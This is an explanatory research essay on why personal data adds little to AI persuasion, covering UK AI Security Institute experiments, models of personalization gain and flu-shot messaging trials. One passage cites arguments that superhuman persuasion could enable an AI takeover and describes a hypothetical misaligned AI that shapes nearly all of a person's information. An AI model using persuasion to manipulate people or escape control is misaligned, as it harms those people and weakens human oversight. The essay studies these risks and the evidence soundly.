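# Does personal data add so little to AI persuasion because user models are weak, or because there is little to gain?

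## The dispute and the terms it needs

Personalized persuasion uses a message tailored to one person to try to change what that person thinks or does. Salespeople and canvassers have long done this by listening, and political campaigns later did it with databases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a different argument for every reader at almost no cost. Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive tailoring makes a message.

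Many people expected personal data to make AI much more persuasive. The worry took its modern form with Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 US presidential election, and language models revived it. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) wrote that "persuasion is most effective when it is personal" and that personalizing it at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier". They supported the first claim with surveys of what customers say they like, which don't measure what changes their minds.

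*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, in which language models argued about politics with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Giving the model personal data about the person it was talking to made the conversation more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points (pp) on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the data added about a twentieth of that.

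That is a small positive effect, and the experiment was large enough to distinguish it from zero. People still call it a null result, partly as shorthand for "too small to matter" and partly because an earlier experiment found no gain. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's messages moved opinion by 4.83 points when tailored to the reader and by 6.20 points when written without personal data. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) lists that experiment under "null effects", and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes the large studies as finding little added value over strong generic prompts. Yet the old expectation persists, and as late as October 2026 *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) described a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization".

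### Two opponents of a carbon tax

Suppose Dana and Omar both oppose a carbon tax. Dana objects to the cost, because her heating bill would go up. Omar could afford it but thinks it unfair, because people with old houses and long drives would pay the most. A campaign has two messages about a plan to return the revenue to households. The cost message is that most families would get back what they paid. The fairness message is that the heaviest polluters would pay the most and poorer families would get back more than they paid.

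A *user model* is whatever a persuader knows or infers about one person and uses to choose what to say. It can be a row in a voter file or what a chatbot has gathered from someone's first two replies. *Personalization* means changing the message according to the user model, so that one person gets a message about cost and another gets one about fairness.

*Audience selection* uses the same data to decide who receives a message. Here the campaign has one leaflet and might send it to Dana but not Omar, because Omar looks unlikely to change his mind. *Microtargeting*, the campaign term for using data to send different messages to narrow groups or individuals, often covers both selection and tailoring. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for example, defines it as picking out particular people and giving them tailored material. The distinction matters because data might be very useful for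 choosing whom to contact and nearly useless for choosing what to say.

The *individual effect* is how far one message would move one person, compared with that same person not receiving it. With invented numbers, in points on the 0 to 100 scale:

| | Cost message | Fairness message |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 3 |
| Omar | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

If the campaign must send everyone the same message, the *best uniform message* is the one about cost, which averages 6 points. Sending each person the message that works best on them averages 7.5, so the *gain from personalization* is 1.5 points.

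The measured gain from personalization depends on the comparison. The personalized campaign gains 7.5 points over sending nothing and 2.5 over sending everyone the weaker leaflet. But a campaign with no personal data can still test both leaflets and send everyone the better one, so personal data adds only 1.5 points. Shchetkina and Berman (2024) use this baseline in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* and warn that differences between people are necessary for a gain but don't guarantee one. If Omar's row were 6 and 4, he and Dana would still respond differently to both messages, but the cost message would work better for both. Even a *perfect user model*, a hypothetical model that correctly predicts every individual effect in the table, would then add nothing.

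### How a persuasion experiment works

Nobody can observe an individual effect. Dana either reads the cost message or she doesn't, and we can't know what her opinion would have been otherwise. Experimenters therefore compare average opinions between randomly assigned groups.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual design. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and randomly assigned each of them a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on that issue from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in writing. Most then talked with a language model instructed to persuade them. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the attitude questions again.

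Comparing scores before and after a conversation is not enough to measure persuasion, because people's answers drift when they are asked the same thing twice. A control group, whose members have no persuasive conversation, accounts for this drift. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average closing scores, adjusted for their opening scores. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads stubborn and suggestible people roughly evenly across both groups.

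To measure personalization, the researchers also randomized whether the model received the participant's data, then compared conversations with and without it. The 0.43-point difference is therefore what a profile provided in advance adds to whatever the model learns during the conversation. The model may learn a considerable amount that way, since Dana will probably mention her heating bill herself.

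The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 0.22 to 0.64 points. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average. The whole interval is above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain. It also ends well below one point, so the experiment probably didn't miss a large average gain, at least for these profiles and conversations.

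In the 2024 experiment, which had 8,587 American participants, the untailored messages did better by 1.37 points. The P value was 0.226, meaning that if tailoring made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. These two figures imply a 95% interval for the gain from tailoring of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. A true gain of 0.43 points falls within that interval, so the two experiments don't contradict each other; the earlier one was too small to detect an effect of that size.

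Hackenburg and Margetts also included a *swapped profile*, a control condition in which GPT-4 tailored the message to somebody else's attributes. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved readers by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by 0.96. An experiment with only those two groups would have made personalization look very effective. But the untailored message moved readers by 8.37 points, so the advantage of a correct profile on that issue was mostly that it avoided the harm done by a wrong one.

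Their untailored condition was not quite a best uniform message either, because GPT-4 wrote a new text for each reader and nobody had tested which text worked best. If anything, this made the untailored condition easier to beat, but the tailored messages still did not outperform it.

### The ceiling reading and the weak-model reading

One explanation, the *ceiling reading*, is that there is little to gain because persuasive effects differ between people too little, or in the wrong way, for any user model to exploit. Its boldest premise comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. Dana and Omar may start and finish far apart, but a good argument shifts both by about six points. If that is right, better data cannot help, because there are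 no meaningful differences in response to predict.

Advertising research points the same way. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found no circumstances in which the ads were unusually persuasive. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues matched political messages to voters in 2023, and their co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting on one attribute brought as much advantage as targeting on several. Hackenburg and Margetts saw no significant difference between messages that drew on one attribute and messages that drew on nine. They suggest that the most persuasive case for a policy may lie in "broadly compelling aspects of the issues themselves".

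AI could become much more persuasive even if there is a limit on how much personalization can add. The best message to send to everyone could improve a lot while knowing the listener still added almost nothing.

The *weak-model reading* holds that the gain is small because the experiments tested poor user models. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* makes an ambitious version of this argument. It claims that many persuasion strategies are hard to use because they work only when refined for the particular target. Human persuaders lack the data and time to do this, whereas an AI system could draw on millions of conversations with similar people. On this view, the experiments so far provide little evidence about how much a really good user model would add. The argument is a conjecture about strategies that nobody has yet demonstrated, but a small gain from a thin profile can't refute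 it. It has four parts, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

The obvious criticism is that the user profiles were crude. The 2024 experiment used ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party, none of which reveals that Dana's objection is cost. This criticism applies less to the 2025 experiments, where the model could receive participants' own written reasons, but the model still had no information about their history or what had changed their minds before. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) notes that earlier work on predicting persuasion relied largely on predefined attributes, and instead infers a profile from people's past writing.

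A model may also make poor use of a good profile. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or treat them all as one typical member, so that a message written for a rural Democrat relies on a stereotype that puts real rural Democrats off. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of up to 20 candidate replies based on the profile, but the gain stayed under one point.

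The interactions were also short. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments use one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message, and that only one of the studies it reviewed had built in personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts had guessed that personal data might be worth more in a dialogue than in a static text. The 2025 experiments used dialogues and offered little support for this guess, but each conversation was only nine minutes with a stranger, whereas a friend or colleague learns how to persuade someone over months.

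Attitude scales record what people say just after a conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, observes that most studies before mid-2026 measured only stated beliefs, not behavior or long-run preferences. The experiments also fix in advance what the persuader must argue for. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, thinks AI systems could excel at finding actions that suit both the persuader and the person persuaded. For example, a persuader who knew Dana well might give up on the tax and offer her a grant for insulation, which would cut emissions and her bills but would count as a failure in an experiment that scores only her support for the tax.

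Hackenburg and Margetts allow for both explanations. They say microtargeting may simply be ineffective, but also that their result may be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data, in which case the true effect could be larger by an unknown amount.

### What hangs on it

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) defines this as persuading meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, and considers it a key capability in many of the most likely routes to an AI takeover. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical system that influences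 you, your close allies and nearly all the information you see.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When they held the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. This fits reasonably well with the ceiling reading, that there is little to gain from personal data, since AI can beat experts with arguments that would work on nearly anyone.

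The doubters mostly think the obstacle is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found hardly any. In one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the campaign's chatbots. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did most of the spending on AI-generated ads and lost badly, but this is weaker evidence because many other factors affect an election. Neither argument establishes what a user model could add. A user model might even help most with getting attention, by finding the opening line that gets Dana to reply. Experiments that pay people to take part cannot measure that benefit.

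The two explanations imply different dangers. If there is a ceiling on what personal data can add, the strongest persuader is whoever has the best general arguments, which opponents can read and answer. If user models are just weak, the advantage goes to whoever holds the longest record of a person's life, and nine-minute tests with a short questionnaire would give little warning of that advantage.

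## How much a perfect user model could add

Whether the ceiling reading is right depends on how much a perfect user model would gain from a given set of messages. If the gain is half a point, better data will never matter much for those messages, but if it is five points, the experiments so far have found less than a tenth of the possible gain. Nobody has measured this maximum directly, but fairly simple arithmetic shows what it depends on and why it could still be large when an experiment finds only a small gain.

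### Why differences between people are not enough

Shchetkina and Berman start with the example of a shop that texts its customers. Message A is "sale ends today" and message B is "there are only a few items left in stock". A customer's spending depends on the message and on the customer's income, which averages 5 on the authors' scale. With each extra unit of income, spending rises by 0.5 after message A and falls by 1.5 after message B.

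They then imagine two experiments that differ only in how well the messages do overall. In the first, customers spend 24.5 on average after message A and 26.5 after message B. Message A works better on anyone with an income above 6, about a quarter of the customers. If a shop sends A to them and B to the rest, average spending is 26.9, so personalization adds 0.4 compared with sending everyone B.

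In the second experiment, A averages 19.5 and B averages 31.5. Income changes the response to each message exactly as much as in the first experiment, but A now works better than B only for people whose income exceeds 11. That is four standard deviations above the average, and practically nobody is that rich. Personalizing therefore yields 31.5, the same as sending B to everyone.

Shchetkina and Berman trace the size of the gain to three parameters. The gain rises with the spread of responses to a single message. It falls with the gap between the messages' average responses and with the correlation of responses across messages, meaning whether the people who respond strongly to one message also respond strongly to the other. The correlation matters just as much as the spread, though researchers had paid most attention to the spread. If Dana is easier to persuade than Omar, whatever the argument,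 the correlation is close to 1, and knowing this helps only with audience selection.

Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that personalization is worthwhile mainly when the standard treatment harms or fails some group. That rule suits a choice between a treatment and nothing, but it is too strict for a choice between messages. The cost message neither harms nor fails Omar, since it moves him by 4 points, but the fairness message would move him more.

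### A formula for two messages

Suppose two messages have the same average effect, and each message's effects on individuals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. For each message, the effect on about two-thirds of people is then within s points of the average. Let c be the correlation between the two messages' effects on the same person.

D is the difference between the two messages' effects on one person. The better message's effect exceeds the midpoint of the two by half the size of D. Because the two messages have the same average effect, sending everyone the same one achieves only the midpoint on average. Always picking the better message for each person therefore adds half the average size of D.

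The standard deviation of D is s × √(2(1 − c)), which shrinks to zero as c approaches 1. For a normal variable centered on zero, the average size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or about 0.8 times. Half of that gives the gain from a perfect user model:

gain = s × √((1 − c)/π)

A real user model can only predict D. Let r be the correlation between its prediction and the truth, so that r is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect user model. The predictable part of D has only r times the full spread, and the gain shrinks in proportion:

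gain = r × s × √((1 − c)/π)

The 0.43-point gain in the large 2025 experiments came from whole conversations, not from a choice between two fixed messages, so the formula is not a model of those experiments. It does show how many different situations could produce a gain of that size. Here are three, with invented numbers:

| | Spread s | Correlation c | Accuracy r | Measured gain | Gain with a perfect user model |
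|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied people, weak user model | 5 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 1.26 |
| Similar people, perfect user model | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Varied people, near-interchangeable messages, perfect user model | 5 | 0.977 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

If the average effect is 9.4 points and the spread is 5, two-thirds of people move by about 4 to 14 points. A user model with r = 0.34 picks the better message for 61% of people, compared with 50% by chance. With a spread of 1.7, two-thirds of people move by about 8 to 11 points, which is closer to Coppock's view that everyone shifts by about the same amount. In the last row, people differ as much as in the first, but anyone open to one argument is also open to the other.

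An experiment that measures a gain of 0.43 points cannot distinguish between these populations. The two explanations imply different individual values of r, s and c, but the measured gain determines only their combination. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the 0.43 estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

Even in the first row, a perfect user model would add only 1.26 points, which is three times the measured gain but small beside an average effect of 9.4. So even if weak user models fully explain the small measured gain, personal data would not make anyone dramatically more persuasive when choosing between two messages like these. A big gain would require either a much larger spread or more messages to choose from.

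### More messages to choose from

A language model can write as many messages as it likes. Suppose there are k of them, with equal averages and the same correlation c between every pair, and each person gets the one that works best on them. The factor 1/√π in the formula, which is 0.56, then gives way to the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The more draws there are, the higher the best one tends to be. With s = 5 and c = 0.8, the gains in points are:

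| Messages | Expected maximum | Gain with r = 1 | Gain with r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

A limit calculated for one set of messages therefore doesn't apply to a persuader that can write new ones. Even if a perfect user model added only 1.3 points to a campaign with two leaflets, it could still add 5.6 points for a chatbot with a hundred arguments. The gain grows more slowly as the number of messages rises, reaching about 7.2 points with a thousand.

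The r = 1 column also gets less realistic as it goes down. Ladhania, Spiess and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Assignment to One of Many Treatment Arms*, show that with many options it becomes infeasible to find the best one for each person consistently, because each option gets a smaller share of the data. If 77,000 participants were split evenly among 100 messages, only 770 people would see each one, and the persuader would have to learn from those 770 how the message works on every kind of person. Ladhania and colleagues partly solve this by grouping options that produce similar outcomes and learning about the groups first, which improved the assignments considerably in their simulations. A persuader might likewise learn that Dana responds to arguments about money without testing every such argument, but it would then miss any remaining differences among them.

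The new messages also have to differ from one another. A hundred paraphrases of the cost message have correlations close to 1 with one another and offer little more choice than a single message. Shchetkina and Berman suggest building messages on different psychological mechanisms, but they note that such messages may also differ more in their average effectiveness, which would make the best uniform message harder to beat.

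In some of their simulations, adding messages reduced the gain from personalization. They gave nine messages in ten the same average effect and let the averages of the rest vary. A small set usually contained only messages with equal averages, so personalization could add a lot. A larger set was likely to include a message that worked better on nearly everyone. Adding messages still made the best personalized campaign more persuasive, but the best uniform message improved faster. This could easily happen with AI, because a system that writes and tests thousands of arguments might find one so good that personal data adds less than it did at the start.

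### Unequal averages and lopsided effects

When the averages differ by d points, the better message on average has a head start, and personalization gains something only from the people for whom the other message overcomes it. Shchetkina and Berman derive the gain for this case. With v for the standard deviation of the difference D, it is

gain = v × φ(d/v) − d × (1 − Φ(d/v))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve lying below that point. For an imperfect user model, r × v replaces v. With s = 5 and c = 0.8 again, and two messages:

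| Gap between averages | Gain with r = 1 | Gain with r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A one-point gap removes a third of the perfect user model's gain and three-quarters of the weak one's. This is a reason to expect little from crude profiles even where people differ quite a lot, since a small hint about someone's preferences rarely justifies switching to a weaker message. But the gaps don't help separate the two readings, because r and the spread still affect the gain only through their product. A perfect user model in the population with s = 1.7 would produce exactly the right-hand column.

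The table assumes that the campaign allows for errors in the user model's predictions and sends the message that is stronger overall when the predictions are uncertain. Personalizing can do harm if the campaign trusts the predictions too much. If they were pure noise and the campaign followed them anyway, half the people would get the weaker message, and with a gap of 3 points between the messages, the campaign would lose 1.5 points by personalizing. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, warn that this happens in practice, because learning what works best for each group takes far more data than learning what works best overall.

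The formula also assumes a bell curve. Suppose instead that each message moves a separate 5% of people 10 points further than it moves everyone else. With two such messages, the formula would predict a gain of 1.3 points, given their spread and correlation. The true gain is 0.5 points, because the choice of message makes no difference to 90% of people. With 20 such messages, everyone has one that fits, so the true gain is 9.5 points, while the formula would predict 4.2.

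That second case resembles the world the Center on Long-Term Risk imagined, where many strategies work only when a persuader refines them for the target. If real arguments behave like this, an experiment with only a few messages would find almost no benefit from personalization even though one existed. If effects are closer to a bell curve, a few messages would give a much better estimate. Knowing the actual distribution of individual effects would help, but an ordinary experiment doesn't reveal it.

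### What one message per person leaves hidden

Suppose the cost message leaves half of its readers at 60 on the agreement scale and half at 50, and the fairness message produces the same split. The gain from personalization depends on which people end at 60 after each message. If they are the same people, the choice of message doesn't matter and the gain is zero. If the people who end at 60 after one message are exactly those who would end at 50 after the other, a perfect user model could bring everyone to 60, which is 5 points above the average of 55 for either message alone.

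The experiment's results look the same in both cases. Each participant reads only one message, so the researchers learn how scores are distributed after each message but not c, which describes how the two scores are related within one person. Adding more participants would not reveal c.

The spread s can't be observed directly for a similar reason. A message that moved everyone by 6 points would leave the scores as widely spread as in the control group. A message that moved some people by 12 points and others not at all could do the same, if the people who moved had mostly started low. Asking for opinions beforehand helps only partly, because people's answers change over time even without a message.

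Researchers can detect some of the gain from recorded traits. If the cost message does better among people who complain about bills, and the fairness message does better among everyone else, then personalizing by that trait must help. The gain measured this way is a minimum, because traits that nobody recorded might have helped more. Li and Brunskill's statistical test has the same limit. It compares the best single intervention with the best personalized rule from a class that the researcher specifies in advance, so a null result is evidence only against gains from that class of rules.

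They applied the test to an experiment that had tried several psychological exercises meant to help nearly 200,000 online students finish their courses. Using six facts about each student to choose the exercise changed completion rates by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. They also tested joke recommendations, using a person's ratings of 90 other jokes as the user model to choose among the ten jokes with the highest average ratings. The personalized choice beat the most popular joke by 0.134 points out of 5, give or take 0.02.

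The joke result shows that a detailed record of past reactions can produce a gain that chance doesn't explain. The gain is still small, under 3% of the scale, even though one would expect tastes in jokes to differ widely. Starting from the ten most popular jokes probably helped to keep it small, because individual tastes matter less when nearly everyone likes all the options. The same might be true of the best arguments for a policy. Li and Brunskill leave open how to test for gains among extremely large sets of options, such as ads that generative AI writes for individuals.

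Watching the same people react repeatedly reveals things that their traits don't. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analyzed repeated marketing experiments on the same customers and attributed about 80% of the gains from their targeting to differences in responsiveness that observable characteristics did not capture. Much of the gain came from choosing whom to contact, since their method contacted far fewer customers, so the result is weak evidence about c. But it does suggest that a short list of attributes can miss most of the useful differences between people. Repeated contact also has a drawback, because customers grew less responsive the more often the company contacted them.

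Noise, by contrast, can make personalization look more valuable than it is, because errors in predicting each person's response to each message look like real differences between people. Shchetkina and Berman explain that these errors inflate the estimated spread and lower the estimated correlation, both of which raise the apparent value of personalization.

### Two flu-shot campaigns

Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two experiments with text messages about flu shots. In the first, 689,693 people received either no message or one of 22 reminders to get vaccinated at Walmart. The second, reported in *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (Patel, Milkman and colleagues, 2022), compared 19 kinds of message with usual care among 74,811 adults who had upcoming appointments at Penn Medicine or Geisinger, two health systems in the northeastern United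 States. On average, the messages raised vaccination rates by 2.0 percentage points in the Walmart experiment and 1.8 in the Penn-Geisinger one.

For each experiment, Shchetkina and Berman used 70% of the data to train five methods of choosing a message for each person. In the remaining 30%, they looked at the people who had happened to receive the message that a method would have chosen for them. The vaccination rate in this group, suitably weighted, estimates what the rate would be if the method chose everyone's message.

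At Walmart, the best uniform message produced a vaccination rate of 31.2%, and the best method raised it to 32.4%, a relative gain of 4%. At Penn-Geisinger, the rate rose from 31.5% to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. Among other things, the method there tended to send a joke about the flu to very young patients who had not had the shot before and no message to older ones, so some of the gain may come from choosing whom to message rather than which message to send.

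The campaigns were very similar, so the difference in their gains needs explaining. The correlation between messages was lower at Walmart (0.61 against 0.80), which should have favored personalization there. But the spread was far larger at Penn-Geisinger (0.267 against 0.078, on a scale where 1 is certain vaccination). When Shchetkina and Berman gave the Walmart experiment the Penn-Geisinger spread in their model, its predicted gain rose from 0.4 to 10.1 percentage points. When they gave the Penn-Geisinger experiment the Walmart spread, its predicted gain vanished.

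Most of that difference in spread came from the data. The health systems had information about their patients that the Walmart data lacked, such as whether they smoked, what they weighed and whether they had had flu shots before. When the analysis used only the kinds of information that both experiments had, the Penn-Geisinger spread fell to 0.089, close to Walmart's. The estimates therefore measure the spread that the available data could predict, which mixes s with the quality of the user model. Someone with only the thinner data would have seen two populations of similar people and might have concluded that there was a ceiling.

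This illustrates well how the weak-model reading could be right, but the 18% looks too high. The gain of 5.8 percentage points is about three times the average effect of sending a message at all. It is also the best of five results, and the other methods gained between 1.0 and 3.4 points. With standard errors of 1.4 points on the uniform rate and 1.8 on the personalized one, much of the lead could be luck. Chance alone could explain the Walmart gain of 1.2 points.

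There are also reasons to doubt the estimated spread and correlation. They describe how likely people are to get vaccinated after each message, not how much the message changes that likelihood. Someone who gets a flu shot every year will probably get one after any message, so a patient's history should raise both the spread and the correlation but add little to the gain. Swapping the spread between the two experiments while holding the correlation fixed ignores this. Taken at face value, the Penn-Geisinger figures also imply that the difference between two messages' effects on the same patient has a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the messages change the average patient's likelihood of vaccination by about 2 points. The most likely explanation is that prediction errors made the correlation estimate too low.

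The single split into training and test data adds to the uncertainty. Li and Brunskill found that methods relying on one random split can give different results when the split changes. In the online-course data, where their own test showed no significant gain, one such method showed a significant gain in 11% of splits.

However, the researchers who wrote these messages were looking for what would work best overall, not designing for personalization. Shchetkina and Berman note that messages meant to provoke varied responses might have produced larger gains. In their model, cutting the correlation at Penn-Geisinger by 1% would add 0.30 points to the gain, while raising the spread by 1% would add 0.17. A campaign that already has decent data may therefore gain more from writing more distinctive messages than from collecting more data.

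A trial has since tested the Penn-Geisinger result directly. *A Prospective Randomized Trial of Personalized Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccinations* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024) describes a plan to randomly assign Geisinger patients to no message, a simple reminder, the best message from the original experiment, or the message an algorithm predicted would work best for them. A machine-learning reanalysis of the original data had suggested that targeting could achieve up to three times the increase from assigning messages at random. The plan called for 25,000 patients in each group that got a message, enough to detect a 1.1-percentage-point advantage for the personalized message over the best uniform one, so a gain near 5.8 points would be easy to detect. Syfrah (2024), a website that reproduces trial records, lists the trial as completed on December 31, 2024, with 77,482 patients enrolled,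 but gives no results.

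## The UK AI Security Institute experiments

If weak user models explain why the gain is only 0.43 points, giving a chatbot more data about people, or a better way of using it, should increase the gain. The experiments that produced this figure partly test that prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), tried three ways of using personal data, each more elaborate than the last.

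The UK AI Security Institute ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part in more than one study.

### Three ways of using a profile

The researchers had each participant's opening score and written reasons, along with nine demographic and political facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party affiliation, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they thought the issue was. The researchers randomly selected whose data the AI would use.

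The first study used the simplest method. The researchers added the participant's opening score and written reasons to the model's instructions, but none of the nine facts. For Dana, the instructions might include her score of 20 for the carbon tax and her worry about her heating bill.

In the second study, the researchers also fine-tuned open models, which means they trained them further, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. About half of the training examples included the participant's score, reasons and all nine facts, so a model could learn which arguments had worked on which people.

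The most elaborate method, used in the second and third studies, was a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At every turn of a live conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies in the second study or 20 in the third, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. About half of the training conversations included the participant's full profile, and the researchers randomized whether the reward model received the profile when it scored live replies. Of the methods in these experiments, the reward model is the closest to the user model in the gain formula, because it predicts which of several messages will change a particular person's opinion most.

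### Whether better methods helped

The supplement to the 2025 paper estimates the gain from personal data separately for each study, type of model and kind of persuasion training. "Research-tuned" models are open models that the researchers trained for conversation themselves. "Developer-tuned" models, such as GPT-4.5, came already trained by their developers.

| Study | Models | Persuasion training | Gain from personal data (pp) | 95% interval |
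|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Research-tuned | None | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developer-tuned | None | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | Developer-tuned | None | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | None | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| 2 | Research-tuned | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
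| 2 | Research-tuned | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer-tuned | None | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | None | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

All eleven estimates are below one point, which is good evidence that there is little to gain from personal data. The gain stayed small even though the profile grew from two items to eleven and a predictor trained on tens of thousands of conversations replaced a few lines of instructions. The estimates vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere.

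The estimates are too imprecise to show that the gain was the same, though. Weighted by precision, the average gain is 0.39 points for models without persuasion training, 0.02 with fine-tuning alone and 0.67 wherever a reward model chose the replies. The 95% interval for the difference between 0.39 and 0.67 runs from about −0.2 to +0.8. So personal data may have added no more with a reward model than with plain instructions, or it may have added two or three times as much.

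The elaborate methods were also weaker tests of personalization than they might seem. Fine-tuning made the models only 0.26 points more persuasive overall, which could be chance, so personalized fine-tuning had little effect to improve on. The reward model did make the research-tuned models more persuasive, by 2.32 points, but its training data averaged about 80 conversations per issue, half of them with a profile. That isn't much data for learning which arguments suit which people, unless the same patterns hold across many issues.

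The reward model also had little variety to choose from, because all 12 or 20 replies came from one model following one set of instructions. If Omar's chatbot wrote 20 versions of the cost argument, the reward model could not pick the fairness argument, however much information it had about him. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reward model would probably have done better if it could have chosen between strategies as well. They also suspect it helped developer-tuned models less because those models' replies were more alike.

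### Larger levers

Personal data was one of several things the researchers varied. These are the average effects, again in points on the agreement scale:

| Change | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Reward model, with developer-tuned models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
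| Reward model, with research-tuned models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The 2.29 points are relative to a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.50 points presumably come from changes in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training.

Personal data ranks last, but not by much among finished commercial models. For those, the reward model added 0.63 points, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 0.32 points, which could easily be due to chance. The large improvements came from better general training and from telling the model to use facts.

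### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues explain most of these differences by *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted 466,769 of these claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight sets of instructions tested, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

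Density accounts for an estimated 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75% among developer-tuned models, but it can't explain all of it. In the third study, models told to emphasize what other people believe made 12 claims per conversation, yet were 0.9 points less persuasive than models given the basic instruction, which made four. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between density and persuasiveness is 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99.

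Two of the eight strategies resemble what a good listener would do. In "deep canvassing", the model was told to draw out the participant's views before arguing, and in "moral reframing", to tie the argument to the participant's own values. Deep canvassing did 1.5 points worse than the basic instruction, and moral reframing did 0.8 points worse. Both kinds of conversation contained few facts, so perhaps the questions and the talk of values left less room for evidence. The researchers caution that AI may be bad at these techniques, for example because people find it less empathetic than a human.

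People could differ a lot in what persuades them, and a user model would still add little if the chatbot had room to cover all the main arguments. A chatbot that makes 25 claims about a carbon tax will probably mention both heating bills and fairness. Someone persuaded by the first and someone persuaded by the second will each hear the argument that works on them, even though the chatbot doesn't know which person is which. So even if facts work on everybody, people may not be alike. Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the view that they are, writing that their findings support theories that assume small differences in how people respond.

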